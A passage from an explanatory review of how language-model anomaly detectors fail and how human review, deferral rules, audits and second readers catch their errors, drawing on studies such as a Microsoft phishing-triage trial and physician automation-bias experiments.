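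A higher abstention rate catches more errors but creates more work for people. In the video test, accuracy on the videos that the system kept was highest when it abstained on 25%. In a second test, on photographs of wounds, Zhang and colleagues calculated that the best abstention rate fell from about 30% when human review was cheap to 5% when it was expensive. The method also needs considerable computing power, since five models must each complete three steps for every case. Three models gave most of the benefit on the videos, but two were 6 to 8 percentage points less accurate than three.

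Using one model's confidence in its answer takes less computation, but it separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven ways of reading confidence in four models that answer questions about images. It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Across the models and three benchmarks, the seven methods had median scores between 0.72 and 0.83, so the wrong answer had the higher confidence in roughly a fifth to a quarter of such pairs. The paper also showed that the confidence can change while the answer stays the same.

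*M3-AD* (2026) reports that models inspecting industrial products are often wrong with high confidence, and tries to solve this by training them to revise doubtful verdicts. During reinforcement learning, the model gains 1 point if its revision corrects an error and loses 1 if it makes a correct verdict wrong. It loses half a point if reflecting doesn't change whether the verdict is correct, which discourages unnecessary reflection.

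This training raised the average accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 66.6% to 80.6%, which still leaves about one verdict in five wrong. Training on examples without reflection raised accuracy to 73.7%, so reflection accounts for only part of the gain. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 79.9% without the training. The trained model still did much better than the untrained self-review in Tsegai and colleagues' study.

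It is also possible to ignore what the model writes and use only its probabilities. Abdelkarim, Alexos and colleagues, in *Generation-Based Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection for Nuclear Fusion Target Polishing*, trained models on video and vibration data from normal polishing runs. For each new clip, software calculates

margin = L_anomalous − L_normal

where each L is the model's loss, a measure of how improbable it finds the clip when the clip carries that label. A small or negative margin indicates an anomaly, and the team sets the cutoff using normal clips. The best language model classified all 21 normal clips and 17 of 19 anomalous ones correctly. A specialised detector got only one fewer clip right overall, so a test of 40 clips can't show which is better. An invented sentence can't influence this kind of verdict, but the operator also receives no explanation to check.

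### Letting the model write the detector

A language model doesn't have to see the monitored data at all. Berghaus (2026), in *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, used one to write short Python programs that detect anomalies in time series. The search, published in October 2026, works as follows:

1. Software adds artificial anomalies to part of the training data. Examples include a frozen sensor and a cycle of the wrong length.
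2. The model reads the current program and the scores of earlier versions, then edits the program.
3. Fixed test code, which the model can't change, measures how well the new version finds the artificial anomalies.
4. After about 100 rounds, which take an hour, the software keeps the program with the best score.

Claude Opus 4.8 produced the best programs, one for single variables and one for many. The first describes each short window of readings with 19 numbers, mostly about how the signal's energy divides between fast and slow rhythms. One of them reacts when part of the window goes quiet, which should help with the frozen sensors that forecasting tends to miss. The program then calculates how far the window lies from normal windows, using the Mahalanobis distance:

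d² = (φ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ)

Here φ is the list of 19 numbers for the window, μ is the average list for normal windows, and Σ describes how the numbers vary together. The distance can therefore be large when each number looks normal but their combination is unusual.

On TSB-AD, a standard benchmark, the two programs ranked first in 9 of 16 dataset groups on VUS-PR, a score that combines precision and recall over many thresholds. The next best detector, Time-RCD, ranked first in three. The single-variable program averaged 53.9 out of 100, while the most similar published methods scored 35.0 or less. This program takes about five microseconds per reading on one processor core. Berghaus could run the searches within $20 subscription plans.

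The single-variable program was well behind other methods on stock prices, and on a second benchmark the much older KMeans method had better precision scores for single variables. The choice of model also mattered, since searches with GPT-5.6 Terra and MiniMax-2.5 produced much weaker single-variable detectors. The main risk comes from the artificial anomalies. Berghaus notes that the detector may miss types that the generator doesn't represent well, and a good test score wouldn't reveal this.

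### Extracting physical rules from documents

Industrial systems offer another source of tests, since their sensors have to obey physical laws. Abshari, Fu and Sridhar (2024), in *LLM-assisted Physical Invariant Extraction for Cyber-Physical Systems Anomaly Detection*, asked a language model to read the technical documentation of an industrial test facility and propose invariants, relationships that should always hold in normal operation. For a water tank, it proposed

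d(level)/dt = α · inlet − β · outlet

where "inlet" and "outlet" are the positions of the two valves. The documents didn't give the valves' dimensions, so the model left α and β open instead of inventing them, and software estimated them from data.

The model proposed 23 invariants. To test each one, software divides the normal data into segments and fits the equation to each segment. If the relationship is real, the fit should be similarly good in all of them. The software also rejects any invariant that averages more than two false alarms per training file. Nine invariants remained, two of them identical.

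To detect attacks, software fits the accepted equations to successive windows of new data (for example, 30 minutes each) and flags a window if its fitting error is more than three standard deviations above the average. If an attacker fakes the water level reading, it no longer matches the valves and the error rises.

The system found 24 of 58 attacks and raised 2 false alarms. Abshari and colleagues emphasise its precision of 92.3%, but its recall was only 41%. Testing the rules on normal data filters out invented relationships that would cause many false alarms. It can't recover relationships that the model failed to propose, and the system misses any attack that breaks none of the accepted rules. More rules might catch more attacks, as the researchers suggest, but they could also add false alarms.

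### Re-checking another detector's candidates

A conventional detector can also run first, with the language model judging only the cases that the detector flags. This gives the model fewer chances to fabricate findings, but the model can't recover anomalies that the detector missed. If the detector finds 90% of anomalies and the model wrongly rejects 20% of those, the combined recall is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

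That 20% is realistic. In *Refining Time Series Anomaly Detectors using Large Language Models* (2025), the model that removed the most false alarms missed almost a fifth of the anomalies. It was a 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 that received the data as images. A text-only model with 70 billion parameters classified every candidate as real, so it removed no false alarms.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in software security. Its system, EVIDENT, examines warnings from a program that looks for bugs in Android drivers. The language model reconstructs the context of each warning, such as how other code uses the driver, and the conventional analyser then decides whether the warning still holds. Systems that let the language model decide often removed more false alarms, but they discarded confirmed bugs with every model tested.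 Letting the model make the final decision after the analysis brought no benefit. Its decisions usually matched the analyser's, and when they differed, the model sometimes discarded a confirmed bug.

For robots, running the detector before the language model also solves a timing problem, because the model may take too long to respond to a hazard. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that pairs a fast detector with a slower language model. The robot plans several safe fallbacks in advance, such as landing in different places. When the detector raises a warning, the robot keeps all of them within reach until the model responds, usually by slowing down. The robot then continues its task or carries out the fallback the model has chosen.

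AESOP guarantees that the robot can reach the chosen fallback within a fixed number of steps if the model answers within a set time. It does not guarantee that the model's answer is correct. If the model labels a scene harmless for a fabricated reason, the robot carries on, and if the fast detector misses a hazard, the model never assesses it.

### One program to review instead of many answers

When a model analyzes each input itself, every answer has to be checked because any of them could contain a fabrication. If the model instead writes a detector or an invariant in advance, it can fabricate only during that step. Engineers can read the program, test it on past incidents and correct it before it handles live data. The program then applies the same rule to every input and can't make up log lines.

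Having the model write a detection program, rather than judge each input itself, makes review much more manageable. But a mistake in the program affects every input of the same kind, whereas a fabricated log line affects only one verdict. The benefit therefore depends on the quality of the tests, which need repeating when the monitored system changes. Someone also has to read the program, since it may rest on a false assumption that the tests don't check.

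EVIDENT falls between the two approaches. Its model still does new work for each warning, but it produces a reconstruction that software can validate and engineers can inspect. A model's written explanation of why there is no bug can't be tested in the same way.

The measures address different errors, so a monitoring team can combine them:

| Measure | Error addressed | Error left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
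| Checking citations in code | Invented records, altered quotations and numbers | Wrong conclusions from real records, false reassurances in the source | Very low |
| Requiring evidence that fits the cause | Conclusions without a supporting observation | Causes that the rules don't describe | Writing and updating the rules |
| Sampling one model repeatedly | Inventions that vary between answers | Errors that the model repeats | Several calls per question |
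| Measuring disagreement among models | Cases that the models interpret differently | Errors that the models share | Several models per case, plus human review |
| Abstaining when confidence is low | Errors that come with low confidence | Confident errors | Little computing, plus human review |
| Training the model to revise | Some wrong first verdicts | Errors that survive revision | Labelled examples and training |
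| Having the model write a detector | Fabrication during monitoring | Anomaly types missing from the tests, mistakes in the program | A short search, testing and code review |
| Extracting physical invariants | Proposed rules that the data contradict | Anomalies that break no accepted rule | Documentation and clean data from normal operation |
| Re-checking a detector's candidates | The detector's false alarms | Anomalies that the detector misses or the model rejects | One or more calls per candidate |

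## How is human review supposed to catch what the model gets wrong?

Every technical measure leaves some errors, and most designs rely on a human reviewer to catch them. Review fails if the case never reaches the reviewer or if the reviewer accepts the model's mistake.

### How many anomalies get past both

Suppose that reviewers check all of the model's flags and some of its dismissals. The share of anomalies that still gets through, the residual miss rate, is

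m[(1 − s) + s·e] + (1 − m)·c

- m is the share of anomalies that the model dismisses.
- s is the share of dismissals that a person sees.
- e is the chance that the person accepts a wrong dismissal.
- c is the chance that the person rejects a correct flag.

The first part of the formula covers the anomalies that the model dismissed. Nobody reviews a share 1 − s of them, and reviewers accept the model's dismissal for a share e of the rest. The second part covers anomalies that the model flagged correctly but a reviewer closed as false alarms.

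If a team picks dismissals to review at random, s is the same for right and wrong ones. If the system picks doubtful dismissals for review, people should see a larger share of the wrong ones, and s in the formula is that larger share.

In a fair test to estimate e, reviewers see the model's verdict, confidence and explanation just as they normally do. Automation bias may make them miss more anomalies when they see this output, so a test without it could underestimate e. A fair test also uses anomalies that the model actually dismissed, since these may be harder than average. The same applies to c.

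The values of e and c also depend on the reviewer. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), three analysts escalated 62.2%, 17.2% and 24.2% of the same queue of alerts. Analysts who differ that much are unlikely to have the same e and c, although escalation rates are not error rates.

### Five ways to arrange review

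The table applies the formula to 1,000 anomalies, and all its figures are invented. It assumes that the model dismisses 20% of anomalies, and that reviewers accept 30% of the wrong dismissals they see and reject 5% of correct flags. The last row assumes that reviewers who can't see the verdict overlook only 20% of the anomalies the model dismissed.

| Arrangement | Dismissed and never seen | Wrong dismissals accepted | Correct flags rejected | Total missed |
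|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| A person checks every case | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A person checks only the flags | 200 | 0 | 40 | 240 |
| Flags, plus uncertain cases that include half of the wrong dismissals | 100 | 30 | 40 | 170 |
| Flags, plus a random 2% of dismissals | 196 | 1 | 40 | 237 |
| A second reader judges every case without seeing the verdict, and either can escalate | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

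A person who checks every case has a chance to catch any kind of error, including fabricated evidence, unsupported inferences and misclassification, but the volume makes this difficult. At one minute each, 100,000 events would take 1,667 hours, or one eight-hour shift for more than 200 people. Security analysts already process tens of thousands of alerts a day, according to Tsegai and colleagues, and only a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins.

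Checking only the flags takes far less work and removes false alarms, including those based on log lines the model invented, but it can't recover anomalies the model missed. In the example, it raises the number of misses from 200 to 240 because reviewers wrongly reject some correct flags.

A model that only sorts the queue can also, in effect, dismiss alerts if analysts never reach the bottom. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) reports that users of one such system kept its default order in 97.4% of sessions, which may well have been because the order was good.

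Deferral sends a reviewer errors the model makes with low confidence but misses the confident ones. In Zhang and colleagues' test on home videos, the system did not defer about 180 of its roughly 220 errors. No person took part in the test, and the researchers scored only the videos the system kept, so the results don't show how many of the deferred videos a reviewer would have judged correctly.

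Reviewers audit a random sample of dismissals mainly to estimate how many anomalies the model is missing, so that the team can change the model or the rules. The audit corrects very few errors directly.

A second reader who doesn't see the model's verdict can't copy it. In the example, having such a reader judge every case misses 60 fewer anomalies than ordinary review of every case, but only 20 of those come from hiding the verdict. The other 40 come from letting either the model or the reader escalate a case, which also escalates every false alarm that either raises. Hiding the verdict doesn't help if the reader works from the same faulty material as the model, such as a wrong caption instead of the video.

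None of these arrangements can recover an anomaly that never reached the model, such as the attacks that Canale's conventional detectors missed.

### Evidence from breast screening

Breast screening offers unusually good evidence on second readers. In many European programmes, two people examine each woman's X-rays, and either can suggest recalling her for more tests. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes a Dutch programme in which the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. Adding the second reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens and the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%, or about seven or eight extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

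*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.12 million women in England to examine the effect of hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader wanted to recall her, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time when the decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. If the first reader did not want to recall her, the second reader suggested a recall about 2.3% of the time, whether or not the decision was visible.

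Seeing a flag therefore seems to have influenced the second readers, but seeing a dismissal made no clear difference. This doesn't settle whether e depends on seeing the verdict. Nearly all the women were healthy, so the 2.3% figure is weak evidence about the few whose cancer the first reader had missed.

Hiding the first reader's decision from the second had no clear effect on the number of cancers found in England, where other readers resolved every disagreement. Cooper and colleagues also describe an earlier Dutch study of a programme without that step, in which hiding the decision was associated with a rise in the share of cancers found, from 76% to 83%, and with more biopsies of harmless tissue. The English comparison is uncertain because the screening centres differed in other ways. Where the second reader could not see the decision, the first reader recalled fewer women too, which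 can't be an effect of hiding the first reader's own decision.

How much a first opinion influences a second reader may depend on who gave it. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 11 readers in Scotland, where the second reader could choose to look at the first opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were. Analysts who think of a model as the more experienced colleague might also defer to it, though this study involved only human readers.

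### When a case is worth reviewing

A team that can't review everything needs a rule for choosing cases. Let p be the probability that a case is an anomaly, d the reviewer's chance of catching it, L the cost of a miss and R the cost of a review. Closing the case unseen costs pL on average. Reviewing it costs R, plus p(1 − d)L for the anomalies that the reviewer misses. Review is therefore cheaper when

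R + p(1 − d)L < pL, which simplifies to p·d·L > R

A case is worth reviewing when its probability of being an anomaly, times the reviewer's chance of catching it (d), times the cost of a miss, exceeds the cost of review. If the reviewer sees the model's dismissal, d equals 1 − e. The cost of review should include the time reviewers waste by escalating harmless cases.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a review costs $20, a miss costs $10,000 and reviewers catch 80% of the anomalies they see. Review is then worthwhile when the chance that an alert is an attack is above 20/8,000, or one in 400. If the chance is 1%, a review prevents an average of $80 in losses, which is more than its $20 cost. At 0.1%, it prevents only $8, so the team should close the alert without review. Canale's policy lets the model close an alert with a confidence of 0.9. If that confidence were accurate, up to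 10% of such alerts could be attacks, and reviewing them would prevent an average of up to $800 in losses per alert.

An overconfident model makes the rule fail by supplying a p that is too low. Suppose it gives each of 10,000 alerts a 0.1% chance of being an attack, when 2% of them are attacks. The rule closes them all, which saves $200,000 in review costs. The model's figure implies 10 attacks, but there are 200, and reviewers would have caught 160 of them. Missing those costs $1.6 million.

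This kind of error is common. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that language models systematically overstate their confidence, and that this can get worse over tasks with many steps. One remedy is to measure how often dismissals at each stated confidence level are wrong, and to use that frequency as p. This requires people to review some confident dismissals as well as doubtful ones.

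The survey adds that review can help more when an error is reversible, regardless of how probable the error is. If an agent opens the wrong file, someone can easily close it, but nobody can take back an email sent to the wrong person. A reviewer can do little if the agent defers only after an irreversible step, so the timing of a deferral matters as well as its accuracy.

### Learning when to defer

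Since the 1950s, researchers have studied classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is too low. A fixed confidence threshold makes sense if declining is equally bad in every case. But human reviewers also make mistakes, and may make them more often on some cases than others. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) therefore uses one predictor to estimate an algorithm's chance of error on a medical image and another to estimate the doctors'. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) proves that, for any given model, the best policy for choosing which cases to send to a person depends on the difference between the model's expected loss and the person's on each case.

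Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. Their method adds "defer" as an extra class, so a system that sorts images into ten classes has eleven possible outputs. Training raises the score of the correct class, and also raises the score of "defer" whenever the expert got that example right. In use, the system defers if "defer" scores at least as high as every ordinary class. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this approaches the rule

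defer if P(expert is right) ≥ P(model is right)

Finding a good combination of classifier and deferral rule can still be hard, even when both are very simple. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Who Should Predict?* that when each splits the data with a straight boundary, finding a pair with few errors is NP-hard, even if a pair with no errors exists. This means no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

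Comparing who is more often right can also give the wrong answer for rare anomalies. If a model calls the alert with a 1% chance of being an attack harmless, it has a 99% chance of being right, so the rule assigns the alert to the model over an analyst who is right 95% of the time. But with the invented costs above, the alert is worth reviewing. The rule needs to give more weight to a miss than to a false alarm. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) accounts for different error costs and limits how many cases each expert receives.

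Because reviewers can handle only so many cases, the best threshold for sending them one changes during the day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a language model passes questions to a queue of experts. The best policy sends a question to the experts when the expected loss from accepting the model's answer exceeds the loss from adding a case to the queue, including the delay to later cases. As the queue grows, the system accepts answers it would otherwise have sent for review. In security monitoring, an attacker might exploit this by flooding the queue with harmless alerts.

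Saketos and colleagues also address the problem that the system gets feedback only on the questions it defers. If a few lucky results make one confidence level look reliable, the system stops deferring answers at that level and gets no feedback that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by using a cautious estimate of accuracy. Over 50,000 questions, their formula assumes that a confidence level with 10 correct answers out of 10 could have an accuracy as low as 27%. After 100 out of 100, the figure rises to 88%. The researchers tested the method on mathematics and medical questions and assumed that the experts were always right (an e of zero).

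Human reviewers can become less accurate as they tire. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly passed, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper proposes a system that tracks whether an expert's recent answers were right and defers to the expert less often when those answers have been poor. In tests with simulated experts on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it beat a version that ignored time. But it needs someone to verify the expert's answers soon afterwards, which is difficult in monitoring because a missed anomaly may not come to light for months.

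### Auditing what the model dismissed

To begin an audit, a person examines a random sample of dismissals from scratch. Suppose a team checks 300 and finds no missed anomalies. If 1% of all dismissals were misses, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore be about 95% confident that misses make up less than 1% of dismissals. For a sample of n with no misses, the 95% upper limit on the share of dismissals that are misses is roughly 3/n.

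This limit holds only if the auditor recognises every miss. An auditor who overlooks 30% of them has effectively checked only 210 dismissals, which raises the limit to about 1.4%.

A limit of 1% provides little assurance when anomalies are rare. In the earlier example, 10 of 100,000 events were real anomalies. Even if the model dismissed every event, including all 10 anomalies, a sample of 300 would contain no misses about 97% of the time. The 1% limit would allow for 1,000 missed anomalies. To show that the model misses no more than one anomaly in ten, the team would need to check about 300,000 dismissals, or every event for three days, without finding a miss.

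The confusion comes from dividing missed anomalies by the number of dismissals instead of the number of anomalies. When Tsegai and colleagues tested AIDA, 99.3% of its dismissals were harmless, while it missed 3.1% of attack alerts. The first figure would be even higher if attacks were rarer, whatever the quality of the model. If only 10 of 10,000 alerts came from attacks, 99.96% of dismissals by the Direct-Prompt approach, which missed 40% of attack alerts, would still be harmless.

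Lawyers face the same issue when software selects documents for a court case. They sample the discarded documents to estimate "elusion", the share that is relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that a sample of 2,399 documents gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, and that this led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399". That margin is too wide to be useful for an anomaly that occurs once in 10,000 events.

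A monitoring team can learn more by sampling heavily from dismissals with high risk scores, then weighting the results to represent all dismissals. It can also plant known anomalies in the data. If the model dismisses 20 of 100 planted cases, it probably misses between 13% and 29% of anomalies of that kind. Passing those 20 dismissals to reviewers during normal work then gives a rough estimate of how often reviewers fail to catch the model's misses. Real anomalies may be harder to recognise than planted ones, so both estimates could be too low.

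### What reviewers need in order to disagree

*Decoding Anomalies! Unraveling Operational Challenges in Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Validation* (Kim, Locke and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulties experts had when checking a detector's flags at a software company. The company's software helps manufacturers track their use of chemicals and comply with health and safety rules. Over 12 months, the researchers worked with the company and interviewed eight people, including managers and environmental scientists. They don't describe the detector as a language model, but the experts' difficulties would apply to one too.

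Data processing could create anomalies. In Kim and colleagues' example, a customer enters a value of 1.5 on three consecutive days and then switches to entering 1.5 once a week. If the software spreads each weekly value over five days, the new daily value is 0.3, which looks suspiciously low. If it adds up the values by week instead, the first week totals 4.5, which looks suspiciously high. An expert who saw the original entries might find nothing wrong, because every entry is 1.5. The researchers therefore displayed the monthly, weekly and daily values side by side, which satisfied both the experts who wanted a summary and those who wanted detail.

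Reviewers of a language model's output need the original records, not just the model's summary of them. To judge whether real evidence supports a conclusion, they may also need records the model never retrieved.

Kim and colleagues found that experts felt compelled to follow the detector when nobody could explain an anomaly. When the experts asked why the model had flagged a value, the only answer might be that the value was rare. A better explanation required knowledge of the business, which the experts themselves were supposed to provide. If they accepted a flag without understanding it, their approval could become training data for the next version of the detector, a process the researchers describe as circular.

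The study is an experience report from one company and includes no count of how often experts accepted wrong flags. It also covers only flags, so it provides little evidence about events the model dismisses. It still illustrates why a reviewer's agreement is weak evidence that the model was right. The researchers suggest explaining flags with simple rules and similar past cases, which experts can check against their own knowledge.

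Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the model before its decision takes effect. If the system has already isolated a machine or deleted an account, a reviewer can only repair the damage. An analyst who has to justify every override to a supervisor, but can accept a verdict with one click, has a reason to accept it. AIDA records its evidence and internal objections, which could make disagreeing easier, but Tsegai and colleagues have not yet tested how this record affects analysts' decisions to override.

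Finally, reviewers need enough time. The detector in the earlier example raised about 1,009 flags a day. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 21 analysts a full eight-hour shift. A team of five would have less than two and a half minutes per flag. That is enough time to confirm that a quoted log line exists, but rarely enough to check whether the model's interpretation of it is correct.

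## Do human reviewers catch the model's errors in practice?

Reviewers catch many of a model's errors, but they are much more likely to miss an attack when the model has wrongly labelled it harmless. In a randomised trial, security analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed 46% of the attacks, while analysts working without the model missed 17% of the same attacks. Wrong advice also makes physicians less accurate in most experiments, though the size of the effect varies a lot. Heavy workloads make the problem worse.

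### Microsoft's phishing trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent sold by Microsoft, Bono's employer. The agent examines emails that employees have reported as suspicious, labels each one "malicious" or "not malicious", and writes a short justification. In the commercial product, the agent closes the emails it labels "not malicious", so analysts review only the rest.

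In the trial, 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft each judged 25 real emails, using screenshots, attachments and other files. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "aware" group (56) saw the emails that the agent had flagged first, along with all of its verdicts and justifications. Bono told this group that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
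- The "blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one attack with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. Each false verdict came with a plausible justification. For example, an attack that imitated Microsoft 365 had the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. The other 23 emails in each queue, 4 of them attacks, had correct verdicts. This gave the agent a precision and recall of 80%, close to Microsoft's measurements on large samples.

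The table shows how often analysts reached the same verdict as the agent. The control group never saw the agent's verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts would have reached them anyway.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group agreed | Control group agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | 88% | 82% |
| Correct "not malicious" | 86% | 65% |
| False "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| False "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |

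Only the differences for "not malicious" verdicts were statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts did not accept "malicious" verdicts without scrutiny. But each analyst saw only one false "malicious" verdict, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The data are compatible with an increase of 20 percentage points.

The agent's reassurance seems mainly to have made analysts more reluctant to flag anything. Without the agent, they flagged 83% of the attacks that the agent would have dismissed, but also 35% of the harmless emails. With it, they flagged 54% and 14%. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the general readiness to flag:

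d′ = z(share of attacks flagged) − z(share of harmless emails flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a higher d′ means a group was better at telling attacks from harmless emails. The control group's d′ was 1.3 and the aware group's was 1.2, so the two groups did about equally well.

The scoring also encouraged analysts to accept dismissals. They earned four points for identifying an attack and one for passing a harmless email, and their pay depended on speed as well as accuracy. If a "not malicious" verdict had a 5% chance of being wrong, flagging the email would earn 0.2 points on average and passing it would earn 0.95. An analyst would need strong signs of an attack for flagging to be the better choice. Analysts might check dismissals more carefully in a job where a missed attack does far more than four times as much harm as a false alarm.

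The order of the emails may also explain part of the gap. The aware group saw the falsely dismissed attack among 19 harmless emails, after all the flagged ones, while the control group could see it at any point. A comparison with the blind group would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdict, but Bono doesn't report the blind group's errors by type.

### Time saved and attacks missed

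When analysts reviewed only the emails the agent flagged, they found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group, assuming that the agent makes no mistakes and that 11.8% of emails are malicious. With 80% precision and recall and 20% malicious emails, they found 3.1 times as many. In both cases, 83% of the gain came from skipping emails the agent dismissed, and 17% came from seeing its verdicts and justifications.

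Bono concludes that people should not review dismissals, because they usually agree with the agent and so add little protection. But with the less accurate agent, recall under this policy was 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. Bono treats this as no loss because the difference was not statistically significant, but a non-significant result in a small trial can't establish that recall stayed within about 3 points of the manual level, which is what the paper set out to test.

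The formula for the residual miss rate shows what reviewing the dismissals would add. The agent dismisses 20% of attacks (m = 0.2), and analysts reject 12% of its correct flags (c = 0.12). If nobody sees the dismissals, the miss rate is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.296

so recall is about 0.70. If analysts review every dismissal with the verdict shown, they accept 46% of the wrong ones. The miss rate falls to 0.2 × 0.46 + 0.096 = 0.188, and recall rises to 0.81. If they judged the dismissed emails as well as the control group did, recall would be 0.87.

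It is harder to tell from the paper how long analysts took. It labels its times as seconds per email, but they make more sense as minutes, since nobody could open an email's files and judge them in two seconds. If so, analysts in the aware group spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email and 1.8 on each harmless one. At that pace, a queue of 5 malicious and 20 harmless emails takes 50 minutes, close to the 50.5 that the paper gives for the whole queue.

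The next table applies these figures to 1,000 emails, of which 200 are attacks. The last row uses the control group's times and error rates for the dismissed emails.

| Arrangement | Recall | Attacks missed | Harmless emails flagged | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review flags only | 0.70 | 59 | 22 | 9 |
| Review everything, verdicts shown | 0.81 | 38 | 128 | 33 |
| Review everything, dismissals judged as the control group would | 0.87 | 26 | 288 | 40 |

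Reviewing the dismissals with the verdicts shown would take about 25 extra hours and find about 22 more attacks, or a little over an hour per attack. If only 11.8% of emails were malicious, each extra attack would take about two hours to find. This may be a poor use of time for an overloaded team, but the benefit does not seem minimal, because the review would catch more than a third of the missed attacks.

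If the verdict were hidden, analysts would catch about 12 more attacks but flag 160 more harmless emails. The 0.87 is optimistic, because analysts who received a queue of dismissed emails would know the agent's verdict.

### Automation bias before language models

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Black Box Warning*, a medical review, quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for more information or think through what they already know. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) distinguished complacency, a general tendency to rely on automated advice, from automation bias, which is adopting that advice without an independent check, and explained both by how people allocate their attention.

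The Microsoft trial fits this account. Analysts in the aware group spent about 50% longer on malicious emails than the control group. They also spent less time on harmless ones, although that difference could be due to chance. Focusing on flagged emails is sensible when the agent is right, but it leaves less attention for attacks the agent did not flag.

Clinicians were missing computer errors long before language models. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of cases in which a computer misread a heart trace as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

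The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

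Reviewers do not always defer this much. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of an image-analysis model that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations by pathologists. A pathologist lost accuracy by adopting the model's error in only 12 of those 120. The two studies involved different tasks and measured harm differently, so they don't establish a general rate of automation bias. They suggest that a team needs to measure the rate with its own reviewers.

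### Physicians and planted errors

Most experiments that insert errors into a language model's advice involve physicians, because medical cases have agreed answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included training in evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

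The physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received error-free advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

The control group had good advice instead of no advice, so this gap includes the benefit of good advice as well as any harm from following flawed recommendations. The trial therefore can't show how much worse the physicians with flawed recommendations did than they would have done alone.

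*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), a study in Spain, shows why it matters to compare doctors with and without AI help. In the study, 13 family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The doctors saw live suggestions from an AI assistant in some consultations, while in the others the assistant produced suggestions that nobody saw. The researchers did not plant any of the assistant's errors.

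When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it. Most of the apparent deference to the assistant was therefore ordinary error on difficult cases. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out either a large effect or no effect.

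Overall, the assistant still raised the share of consultations in which a doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

### Explanations can help or merely persuade

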